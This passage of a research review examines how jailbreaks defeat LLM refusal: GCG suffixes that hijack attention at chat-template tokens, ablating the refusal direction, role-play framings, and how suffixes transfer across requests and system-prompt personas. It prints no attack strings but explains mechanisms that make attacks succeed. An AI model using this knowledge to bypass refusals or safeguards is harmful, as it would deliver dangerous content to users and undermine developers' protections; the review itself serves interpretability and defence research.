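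| Change one working suffix into another, one token at a time | Every route passes through refusals | Some routes keep working throughout | Some routes keep working throughout |

(The predictions for a large region and a sum of pushes assume a roughly flat boundary.)

The best evidence for the sum-of-pushes explanation comes from studies of individual tokens. *Mask-GCG* (2025) reports that about 83% of the tokens in a suffix have a high impact and that some of the rest are redundant. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that certain critical tokens do much more than others to suppress refusal. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the suffix property most strongly linked to success on other requests and models was how far the suffix pushes the model away from the refusal direction.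 These results are consistent with tokens contributing unequal pushes to a total, but they don't show that the pushes simply add up, since a token might matter only because of the tokens next to it.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) tested paths between successful jailbreak images. It found a curved path on which every sampled image worked, although many images on the straight line between the same endpoints failed. This suggests that the working images form a region that is connected but not convex. There seems to be no published equivalent for text suffixes.

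*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) mapped where three models fail on natural-language jailbreaks. It placed each prompt on a grid of 625 cells according to how indirect the prompt was and how much authority it claimed, and kept the most harmful result in each cell. 370 of the 394 filled cells contained a failure on Llama 3 8B, compared with 146 of 227 on GPT-OSS-20B and none of about 450 on GPT-5-Mini.

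These maps show that jailbreaks succeeded on Llama 3 8B across many combinations of indirectness and authority, but not how much anyone could edit a particular prompt before it stopped working. Munshi and colleagues interpret the solid areas as extended regions of failure, but neighbouring cells can contain completely different prompts, and a cell counts as a failure if even one prompt in it worked. A model whose jailbreaks were all isolated points could therefore produce the same map, as long as every cell contained at least one.

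The most useful missing experiment on suffixes may be to test whether longer searches produce less fragile ones. Researchers could save working suffixes from early and late in the same GCG run, make the same random edits to each, and sample the model's answers repeatedly. If the later suffixes still worked after more edits, the early ones would be fragile partly because of when the search stopped.

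## What does a jailbreak change inside the model?

Successful jailbreaks usually weaken the internal signal for refusal at the chat-template tokens just before the answer. Suffixes do this mainly by drawing the model's attention away from the request, while natural-language jailbreaks seem to do it in several ways. The evidence comes from open models, most with fewer than 30 billion parameters, because researchers have to read and edit a model's activations to get it.

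### The refusal direction

We can treat the activations for one token at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's,

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

There is one such difference for each combination of layer and template token after the request. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least.

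To remove the direction, the researchers subtracted each activation's component along r at every layer and token. The models then answered many of the 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the new answers. The researchers also added r at a single layer while the models read harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

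Removing the direction didn't always work so well. Llama 2 7B normally gave no harmful answers to a standard set of requests. With the direction removed, it gave them 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but only 22.6% of the time with it. Something other than this direction can therefore still prevent harmful answers.

The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when researchers edit it. Arditi and colleagues accept that it might really represent harm or danger.

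### One direction or several?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of averages to search for refusal directions. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it made the model answer harmful requests but still behave normally on harmless ones.

Many directions qualified, and they formed cones. A cone contains every combination

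λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. With two b's, the cone covers all the directions in a quarter-turn from one to the other. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though the least effective directions in a cone got worse as the number of dimensions rose.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other often became weaker in later layers. They therefore called two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the activations just as closely aligned with the other at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still reduced refusal when removed. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the single direction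 found by averaging.

This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, but it may overstate how many separate mechanisms there are. Every search used the same target answers, which the researchers produced by editing the averaged direction, so some of the new directions may just be other ways to trigger the same behaviour. Five dimensions is also very few compared with the 1,536 in the activations of the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested and the 5,120 in the largest.

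*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture. It computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because the request was unclear, and the directions differed. But editing the activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper suggests that the categories share a core of refusal features, while other features affect the style of the refusal. If so, a single direction is a reasonable summary of whether a model will refuse, but it poorly captures why the model refuses.

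### Recognising harm and refusing

A jailbreak could cause the model to classify a harmful request as harmless, or it could keep the model from refusing a request it still classifies as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model represents harmfulness and refusal at different tokens.

One study examined the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the request resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. At the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later, its activations resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The activations therefore reflect whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and whether the model will answer or refuse at the end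 of the template.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and compared it with the refusal direction. On Llama 2 the cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so to distinguish their effects, the researchers asked the model whether a prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer about a harmless prompt from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no.

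Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal. It caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks on Qwen 2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, caught 17.8%. So in most of these cases, the model still contained the information that the request was harmful when it complied.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that some jailbreaks also lower the harm signal at the end of the prompt. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, another open model.

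These models process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so a role or story placed before the request can change the request's activations, but a suffix can't. A suffix can act only by changing which information from the prompt reaches later tokens.

### How suffixes take over attention

Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For a given token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the head combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

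Arditi and colleagues examined how one suffix affected this process in Qwen 1.8B. They attached it to 128 harmful requests that the model refused, and compared it with random strings of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong at the last token with the random strings, but the suffix reduced it to about the level for harmless requests. In the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction, attention moved from the request to the suffix. They point out that they studied only one suffix on one small model.

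Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. They also made 100 suffixes for each of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B to check the main results. A classifier from the StrongREJECT project scored the answers.

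The researchers first tested which later tokens had to receive information from the suffix for a jailbreak to work. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Almost every attack failed when they did this to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they did it to the tokens at the start of the answer.

Making the model begin its answer by agreeing is evidently part of what a suffix does, but not all of it. To test whether blocking the path stops attacks only by removing the agreeing first word, the researchers blocked the path and forced the answer to start with such a word. Nearly every attack still failed. When they supplied a whole agreeing opening, blocking the path still defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

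Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried to reverse the effect. They took 300 pairs of jailbreak prompts that made the same request, where one prompt had worked and the other had failed. In each pair, they copied what attention had added to the template tokens from the successful prompt to the failed one, without changing the text. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, and slightly more did when they also copied the values for the first few tokens of the answer.

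This is strong causal evidence, because both prompts in a pair contain the same request and the suffix can't alter how the model processes that request. Any difference at the template tokens has to come from the suffix or from how much weight the heads give to each part of the prompt.

### Measuring dominance

To measure how far a suffix takes over, the researchers defined a dominance score. Let Y be everything that attention adds to the last template token at one layer, and Y_T the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix. The score is

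D_T = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y)

where the dot multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. The scores for all the tokens add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 means that the group supplies 80% of the total in the direction of that total. A group can score below 0 if it pushes the other way, and then the others add up to more than 1.

In one example, the request's score faded from about the seventh layer onward, and the suffix's score dominated after the fifteenth. Ben-Tov and colleagues then averaged scores over the upper half of the layers for 30 requests and six kinds of added text. These included random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and a handcrafted jailbreak with an instruction to begin by agreeing. The GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as any other kind.

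Suffixes that produced this effect more strongly, on average across requests, also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 for Gemma 2 and 0.62 for Qwen 2.5.

If suffixes work through this takeover, weakening it should stop them. The researchers took the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and cut the 1% with the largest attention weights to a tenth of their size. They applied the same rule to every prompt, so they didn't need to know which ones contained a suffix. The table gives the results in percent. The attack success rates all start at 60% because the researchers chose 60% of the test prompts from attacks that had worked.

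| Model | Attack success, before and after | Win rate on ordinary instructions, before and after | General knowledge score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The edit does little harm to the model's performance, especially compared with the accuracy that SmoothLLM loses by scrambling prompts. But the attacks weren't designed to evade this defence, and a search that was might find suffixes that spread their influence more evenly. On Llama 3.1, the attacks kept more than a third of their original success, so either the edit misses part of the takeover or some suffixes also work in another way. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't examine the other main component of each layer, which processes each token separately.

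### Why this could make suffixes fragile

None of these experiments tested whether editing a suffix reduces its dominance, so the link to fragility is an inference. It is plausible because a small change in how well a token matches an attention head's query can cause a large change in the token's attention weight.

Suppose a head has to divide its attention between one suffix token and one request token, and the suffix token's matching score is higher by g. The suffix token then gets a weight of

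1 / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is 3, the weight is 95%. If an edit lowers g to 1, the weight is still 73%, but at −1 it is only 27%, and the request gets most of the attention. In that case, the heads that contribute to refusal would again receive the information that the request is harmful.

An edit near the start of a suffix also changes the activations of every later token in the suffix, because those activations depend partly on the earlier tokens. Retokenisation would have a similar effect, which may be why it stopped many GCG attacks.

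The same mechanism could make some suffixes resistant to edits. If g starts at 8, lowering it by 4 still leaves the suffix token with 98% of the weight. If this explanation is right, suffixes with high dominance scores should keep working after more edits than those with low scores. Testing this would take little compute, since calculating the score doesn't require the model to write an answer.

### How a role-play weakens refusal

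Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) made a similar study of natural-language jailbreaks in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play framings and tested them on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the plain requests, but only 0% to 10.4% of the same requests inside a role-play.

For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. Let r be the difference between the average activations for the harmful and harmless versions without the role-play, and δ the same difference with it. They measured how much of the original difference remained as

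ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before, and 0 means that none of it remains in that direction. They calculated this at the request and at the template tokens that open the answer. These are the results in the later layers of the three models that still refused some requests inside a role-play:

| Where | Model stopped refusing | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
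| Request | 0.75–0.80 | – |
| Start of the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is mostly intact at the request itself, even though the role-play begins earlier and could have changed it. The signal is much weaker by the start of the answer. This fits the results of Zhao, Huang and colleagues. Even when the model still refuses, the signal is less than a third of its normal strength, so the role-play evidently came close to working on those requests too.

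Some of the weakening might come from the experimental setup, because for every model except Gemma, the plain requests had a short system message that the role-plays lacked. But Gemma, which had no system message in either case, had almost the same scores as the other models, at 0.80 and 0.11.

Chowdhury and colleagues found causal evidence by editing Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the start of the answer. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in one layer with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points on requests they hadn't used to choose the heads. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Copying the three heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into one without it raised compliance by only 20.5 points, so the scenario doesn't work through these heads alone.

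Other edits in the study were less precise. Moving the activations towards their average when the scenario is absent reduced harmful compliance, but it also raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything will also stop a jailbreak, so stopping one this way is weak evidence of how it worked.

### Do different jailbreaks share features?

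Role-play is only one kind of natural-language jailbreak. Chua, Wu and colleagues compared three attacks in *HARC* (2026) and found a different pattern inside the model for each while it was reading the prompt.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model an unrestricted persona | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

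The PAIR result counts against any account in which the refusal signal alone decides whether the model refuses, since the model complied even though the signal was active. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong once the model had begun a harmful answer, too late to stop it.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) looked for differences across many more attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and recorded whether five open models complied. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the activations at the last prompt token to predict whether a jailbreak will succeed. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

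Kirch and colleagues checked whether the attacks shared features by training probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and testing them on the tenth. Average accuracy was mostly below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Probes did much better on new attacks against a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

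Another possible explanation is that a probe can do well on familiar attacks by recognising which method produced the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so the method alone predicts the outcome well. A probe that relied on recognising the method would fail on a new one even if every jailbreak had the same effect inside the model.

The researchers also used the probes to guide edits to the activations. Pushing the activations one way nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing them the other way lowered it about as much as extra safety training did. This shows that the probes had found features that affect compliance. Edits guided by non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects, which suggests that a single direction doesn't capture everything that affects compliance. But the test requests contained no jailbreaks,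 so the results don't show whether different attacks use different features.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If jailbreaks differ this much, averaging over many of them could hide how any one works. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead look for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse a particular jailbreak.

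Their method, LOCA, starts from a jailbreak that worked and the plain request that the model refused. It pairs up the tokens of the two prompts. It also uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of "concepts", which people label by looking at the text that activates them. LOCA then takes these steps:

1. Estimate, for every token and concept, how much closer the model's first output word would get to its refusal if that concept had the same strength as in the plain request.
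2. Make the change with the largest estimated effect.
3. Recalculate the estimates and repeat.

On Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average, while Gemma 3 27B needed about nine in later layers. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed even after twenty changes. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's message. In the middle layers, it changed more punctuation and template tokens, which fits the other evidence that the refusal signal is concentrated in those tokens.

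In one case study, an AutoDAN jailbreak got Llama to answer a request about illegal firearms. LOCA restored the refusal with two changes in a middle layer. At a template token, it strengthened a concept linked to harmful requests, and at a punctuation mark, it weakened one linked to harmless coding requests. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had suppressed the concept linked to harmful requests and made the request look like ordinary programming. In an earlier layer, refusal returned only after the fifth change, which strengthened a concept linked to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that concept.

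LOCA also fails when a refusal and a harmful answer begin with the same word, because there is then almost nothing for it to correct. In one example, the model started with a refusal and then complied. In another, the harmful answer began with the Roman numeral I, and many refusals also begin with "I". The first word matched in 10% of the Llama jailbreaks and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 jailbreaks, mostly from a few types of attack.

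One of their own checks raises a more serious doubt, because pairing the tokens of the two prompts at random worked about as well as pairing them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of the refused request carry similar safety information, so it hardly matters which one supplies the replacement. If so, LOCA may restore refusal by adding that information wherever it has the most effect, rather than by undoing what the jailbreak did. Running LOCA on harmless prompts would help distinguish these two explanations. If six changes taken from a harmful request also made the model refuse a request for a cake recipe, they wouldn't explain much about why a jailbreak works.

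### Do suffixes and stories take the same route?

GCG suffixes and role-plays seem to exploit the same weak point in different ways. Both can leave the harm signal at the request largely intact while weakening refusal at the template tokens. Edits at those tokens also restored refusal in both cases. This agrees with Leong and colleagues' finding that chat models rely too heavily on the template tokens for safety.

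Before that point, the evidence suggests that jailbreaks work in different ways. GCG suffixes dominate attention far more than the handcrafted jailbreak that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested, even though both came after the request. Natural-language jailbreaks also work differently from one another. PAIR and DAN had nearly opposite effects on the harm and refusal signals.

The comparison is still indirect, because nobody seems to have applied the same measurements to both kinds of jailbreak on the same model and requests. A useful test would be to try the defence that weakens the largest attention weights against role-plays. If it stopped them too, the two kinds would work more similarly than they now appear to.

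If suffixes and stories affect the model by different routes, that would help explain why stories tolerate edits better. A suffix that relies on the strong influence of a few tokens can lose that influence when one of them changes, whereas a story can make the same point in several places. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this crudely by removing whole parts of their role-plays. Removing the persona lowered harmful compliance by only 12.4 points on average. But when they started from a version with no persona, removing the scenario lowered it by 38.4 points, and removing the instructions on how to answer lowered it by 53.7. This suggests that stories also depend on certain parts, though these are whole paragraphs rather than single characters.

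## Does a jailbreak that works once work for other requests and settings?

A suffix made for one request usually works on at least a few others, and the best suffixes work on a large share. Success also depends on the setting. On one older model, adding an ordinary personality description to the system prompt raised an attack's success rate from almost zero to more than half.

### One suffix, many requests

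An attacker can run GCG on several requests at once to get a suffix that works on all of them. Suffixes made for a single request are better evidence of transfer, because the search doesn't select them for working on other requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 1,200 of these single-request suffixes on Gemma 2 2B in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. Most worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes tend to draw the model's attention away from the request, which may be why the content of the request often matters little.

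In *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which suffixes would work on which new requests. They ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each of four models, using different random starting points. This produced 10,000 suffixes per model, and pairing each suffix with the other 99 requests gave 990,000 pairs per model. The 2025 version of the paper had 100 suffixes per request for the two smaller models but only one for the two larger ones. Llama 3 70B labeled the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them.

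The predictors depend on the refusal direction, v. Let a be the activations at the end of the plain request and b the activations after the suffix is added.

- **Refusal connectivity** is a · v, or how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is a · v − b · v, or how far the suffix lowers that activation.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the part of b − a at right angles to v, or how far the suffix moves the activations sideways.

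The researchers rescaled each predictor to a standard deviation of 1, then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each one changes the odds that a suffix works.

| Predictor | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −0.18 (not significant) | −4.85 | −1.38 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 1.06 | 3.45 | 3.61 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.78 | −0.28 |

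A coefficient of c means that raising the predictor by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^c when the other predictors are at their averages. Raising push by one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds by about 21 on Qwen and about 3 on Llama 3.2.

Push helps on every model, but the sideways shift helps on two and hurts on the other two, so it no longer looks like a general predictor. In the 2025 version, the shift helped on all four models, with a coefficient of 1.20 on Llama 2. The newer analysis has 100 times as many suffixes for Vicuna and Llama 2, and it accounts for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger than the predictors suggest.

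The other two predictors, refusal connectivity and push, overlap. Subtracting the second from the first gives b · v, the prompt's final activation along the refusal direction. The regression found a negative coefficient for refusal connectivity and a positive one for push, as we would expect if only this final activation mattered. This isn't very surprising, because Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction for its effect on refusal. The regression doesn't explain why some suffixes produce a larger push than others.

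The predictors also don't work equally well on every model. Together with their interactions, they explain 69% of the variation in the odds of success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Allowing for other differences between individual requests and suffixes raises these figures to 84% and 66%. So the researchers didn't measure most of what makes a request easy or a suffix strong on Llama 3.2.

In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues also tested refusal connectivity more directly by having Vicuna reword each request ten times. Rewordings that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to jailbreak, but the correlation with jailbreak success was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so refusal connectivity explained at most about 3% of the variation. The evidence that push matters is a little better, since suffixes worked slightly more often when the search for them also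 rewarded a larger push.

### Does the request have to be similar?

If GCG tailored a suffix to the meaning of its request, the suffix should work best on similar requests. Ball and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the model's activations for the original request and the new one. When they added similarity to the regression, its coefficient was 0.25 on Qwen and Llama 3.2, 0.62 on Llama 2 and −0.05 on Vicuna. On Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplies the odds of success by about 1.3, compared with 21 for the same increase in push.

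The effect on Llama 2 nearly doubles the odds. All the requests came from one benchmark of harmful questions, and a wider range might show a stronger effect. Still, a suffix's effect on refusal matters much more than how closely the new request resembles the old one.

Some suffixes even failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. This can happen if success depends on the final activation along the refusal direction. As an invented example, suppose that a model refuses whenever this activation is above 4, and that one request starts at 9 and another at 6. A suffix made for the first request lowers its activation by 3, to 6, so the model still refuses. The same suffix lowers the second request's activation to 3, so the model answers. This account also fits another pattern that Ball and colleagues saw, in which many different suffixes worked on some requests, and some suffixes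 worked on many different requests.

Jailbreaks can still work on topics that models refuse very reliably. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares the same requests with and without jailbreaks. Without them, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. With them, it ranged from 14.78% to 22.66%, so the attacks removed most of the difference between topics. These figures combine many attacks and systems, so they don't show how often any one jailbreak would work on a new topic.

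### Do unfinished suffixes work on more requests?

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report in *AnchorRep* that suffixes with a higher GCG loss worked better on other requests. A low loss means the model is more likely to open by agreeing, which should make the suffix a better jailbreak at least for the request it was optimized for.

Researchers tried each of 15 suffixes on 29 new requests to Mistral 7B. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71.3% of the time, and the rest succeeded 46.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that a long search overfits, adapting the suffix to the exact tokens of one request, while an unfinished search finds a more general suffix.

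The sample is too small to support this. The average success rate for all 15 suffixes was 51.3%, which implies that only three were in the high-loss group. One of those three worked on 27 of the 29 requests, and the other two averaged about 60%. Excluding the most successful one leaves two suffixes in the high-loss group and shrinks the gap from 25 points to 14.

The suffixes also came from five different models, and a high loss may just mean that a suffix came from a model that is hard to jailbreak. The comparison could therefore reflect the source model rather than how long the search ran.

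Wertheizer and colleagues also ran a better test of overfitting. They made suffixes for ten requests with searches of six different lengths, and tried each suffix on eight other requests. From the shortest search to the longest, the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06, while success on the other requests rose from 30.0% to 36.2%. Overfitting should have lowered that success rate. The rise, from 24 to 29 successes out of 80, could easily be chance, but there is no sign that longer searches made the suffixes less general. The researchers write in the main text that loss made little difference.

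It is also unclear how much the suffixes contributed, because the researchers give no success rate for the same requests without a suffix. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Mistral 7B failed to refuse 21% of plain harmful requests, so many of the successes after the shortest search may not have needed a suffix. On Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, the success rate on new requests was below 1%.

The Mistral results do match Ball and colleagues' finding about similarity. Suffixes made for cybercrime requests worked on 48% of other cybercrime requests but on 79% of requests about other illegal acts. Success depended more on the kind of new request than on the kind the suffix was made for. Suffixes made for each kind of request worked on at least 67% of misinformation requests and at most 48% of requests about chemical and biological weapons.

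### The same jailbreak with a new system prompt

Developers use system prompts to give a model a role or a tone, so a jailbreak can reach the same model in many settings. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues kept each jailbreak the same and changed only the system prompt.

The researchers tested seven open models on 50 harmful requests with three attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN and LAA. LAA optimises a suffix using the model's token probabilities. They made every jailbreak in the default setting, then sent it again with each of five persona prompts, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits. They set the temperature to zero. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with human labels on 92 of 100.

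These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Model and attack | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
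| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 16 | 24 | 20 | 24 | 12 | 26 |

Without a jailbreak, the models answered none of the harmful requests in any setting, so the personas alone didn't make the models comply. But the personas sometimes greatly changed how well a jailbreak worked.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personas gave a higher success rate than the default. If the default were just another setting, this would happen five times out of six, or in about 17 or 18 combinations. The result means that the default is not a worst case, but not that personas generally make models less safe. In 12 combinations, at least one persona gave a lower rate than the default, and only seven of the 18 increases were of ten points or more.

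No persona made models reliably safer or more vulnerable. The conscientious persona raised LAA's success by 56 percentage points on Llama 2 7B, made no difference on Llama 2 13B, and lowered it slightly on Llama 3.1. The agreeable persona cut AutoDAN's success on Llama 3.1 from 54% to 2%, but raised LAA's success on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 10%. Its description has some bearing on safety, because it tells the model to be a moral compass.

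Both the meaning and the wording of a persona affect how often an attack succeeds. Park and colleagues paraphrased each persona ten times and repeated the LAA test on Llama 2 13B. The five traits stayed in the same order, but the attack's average success rate was 6 to 17 points higher with the paraphrases than with the originals. The attack succeeded 14% of the time in the default setting, 6% with the original agreeable persona, and 18.4% on average with that persona's paraphrases. A developer who tests only one wording could therefore conclude that a persona makes the model safer when most versions of it don't.

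Ordinary roles had similar effects. The researchers tried LAA with 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as one for a data analyst. On Llama 2 7B, all 15 raised the success rate, from 2% to between 10% and 86%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, where the default rate was 14%, some prompts raised the rate and others lowered it, with results from 4% to 64%. The data analyst prompt gave 74% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one.

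All 20 system prompts raised LAA's success on Llama 2 7B, so having any system prompt might be part of the cause. Testing a neutral prompt of the same length would help separate that effect from the effect of the persona or role.

### How general is the jump from 2% to 58%?

The largest jump held up on 520 requests from the same source as the original 50. LAA's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 1.5% in the default setting to 53.9% with the conscientious persona. But on two other collections of harmful requests, it stayed at zero in every setting. The judge for those tests only looked for refusal phrases, which normally overstates success, so the zeros are fairly convincing. The effect of a system prompt on this model evidently also depends on the requests.

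The attack's success also depended on the kind of harm. Among the 520 requests, it failed in all six settings for 67% of those about terrorism and 60% of those about endangering children, but for only 12% of those about malware. The first two groups are small, with 12 and 10 requests.

Temperature accounts for some of the jump. In the default setting, LAA's success on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% at temperature zero to 20% at temperature one, and the gaps between the settings narrowed. Some of these jailbreaks were probably already close to working. At temperature zero, a jailbreak that almost works fails every time, so a slight change in the setting can greatly change the measured rate.

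An attacker wouldn't need to know the system prompt to benefit from it. When the researchers made new LAA suffixes with each persona in the system prompt, about 80% were identical to the originals, and the new ones generally worked no better.

All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest increases were on Llama 2. On Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Vicuna, LAA already succeeded on more than 90% of requests in the default setting, so its success rate could not rise much. We can't tell from these results how much a system prompt changes how often jailbreaks succeed on the leading models of late 2026.

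### Can the activations predict the outcome?

Park and colleagues looked for a sign of these changes inside Llama 2 13B. They recorded the activations at the last token before the answer for all 50 LAA jailbreaks in each of the six settings, and trained a probe to separate the successes from the failures. The probe predicts a prompt's outcome from its position along an axis. They call the axis refusal-related, but they fitted it to jailbreak outcomes, so it isn't the same as the refusal direction.

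Given one successful jailbreak and one failure, the probe put the success further along the axis about 97% of the time. The average position in each setting also correlated with that setting's success rate, at 0.94. This adds little to the first result, because an axis that separates successes from failures will almost automatically give a higher average to settings with more successes. The same 50 requests appear in every setting, so the probe could partly have learned which requests are easy to jailbreak.

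In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on the personas and applied it to the 15 shared roles. It still ranked a success above a failure 89% of the time, but the correlation between a role's average position on the axis and its success rate fell to 0.61, which leaves almost two-thirds of the variation between roles unexplained. They don't claim that position on the axis causes the outcome.

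A single sum might explain both these results and those of Ball and colleagues. The request would set a starting level of refusal, the jailbreak and the system prompt would each raise or lower it, and the model would comply if the total fell below a threshold. If plain requests start far above that threshold, this would explain why the personas never got the model to comply with one.

But the persona results show that the effect of a system prompt depends partly on the jailbreak that follows it, so the two effects don't simply add. On Llama 3.1, LAA succeeded more often with the agreeable persona than with the extraverted one (52% against 38%), while AutoDAN succeeded less often with the agreeable persona (2% against 36%). If each persona made a given model more or less vulnerable by a fixed amount, the personas would rank in the same order for every attack.

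### Fragile wording, many uses

A jailbreak that fails when its wording changes can still work on many requests. Scrambling some characters once stopped most of the working GCG suffixes in the SmoothLLM tests, yet the strongest of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes worked on up to 60% of requests when copied exactly. An attacker can paste a suffix unchanged, so its fragility protects a model only if the defender scrambles the prompt.

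A jailbreak's robustness to edits differs from its ability to work for other requests because the two changes affect different parts of the prompt. Editing the suffix can remove the tokens that push the model away from refusal, while a new request leaves those tokens in place and mainly changes how strongly they need to push. Even an unedited jailbreak can depend heavily on its setting, as AutoDAN's prompts did on Llama 3.1.

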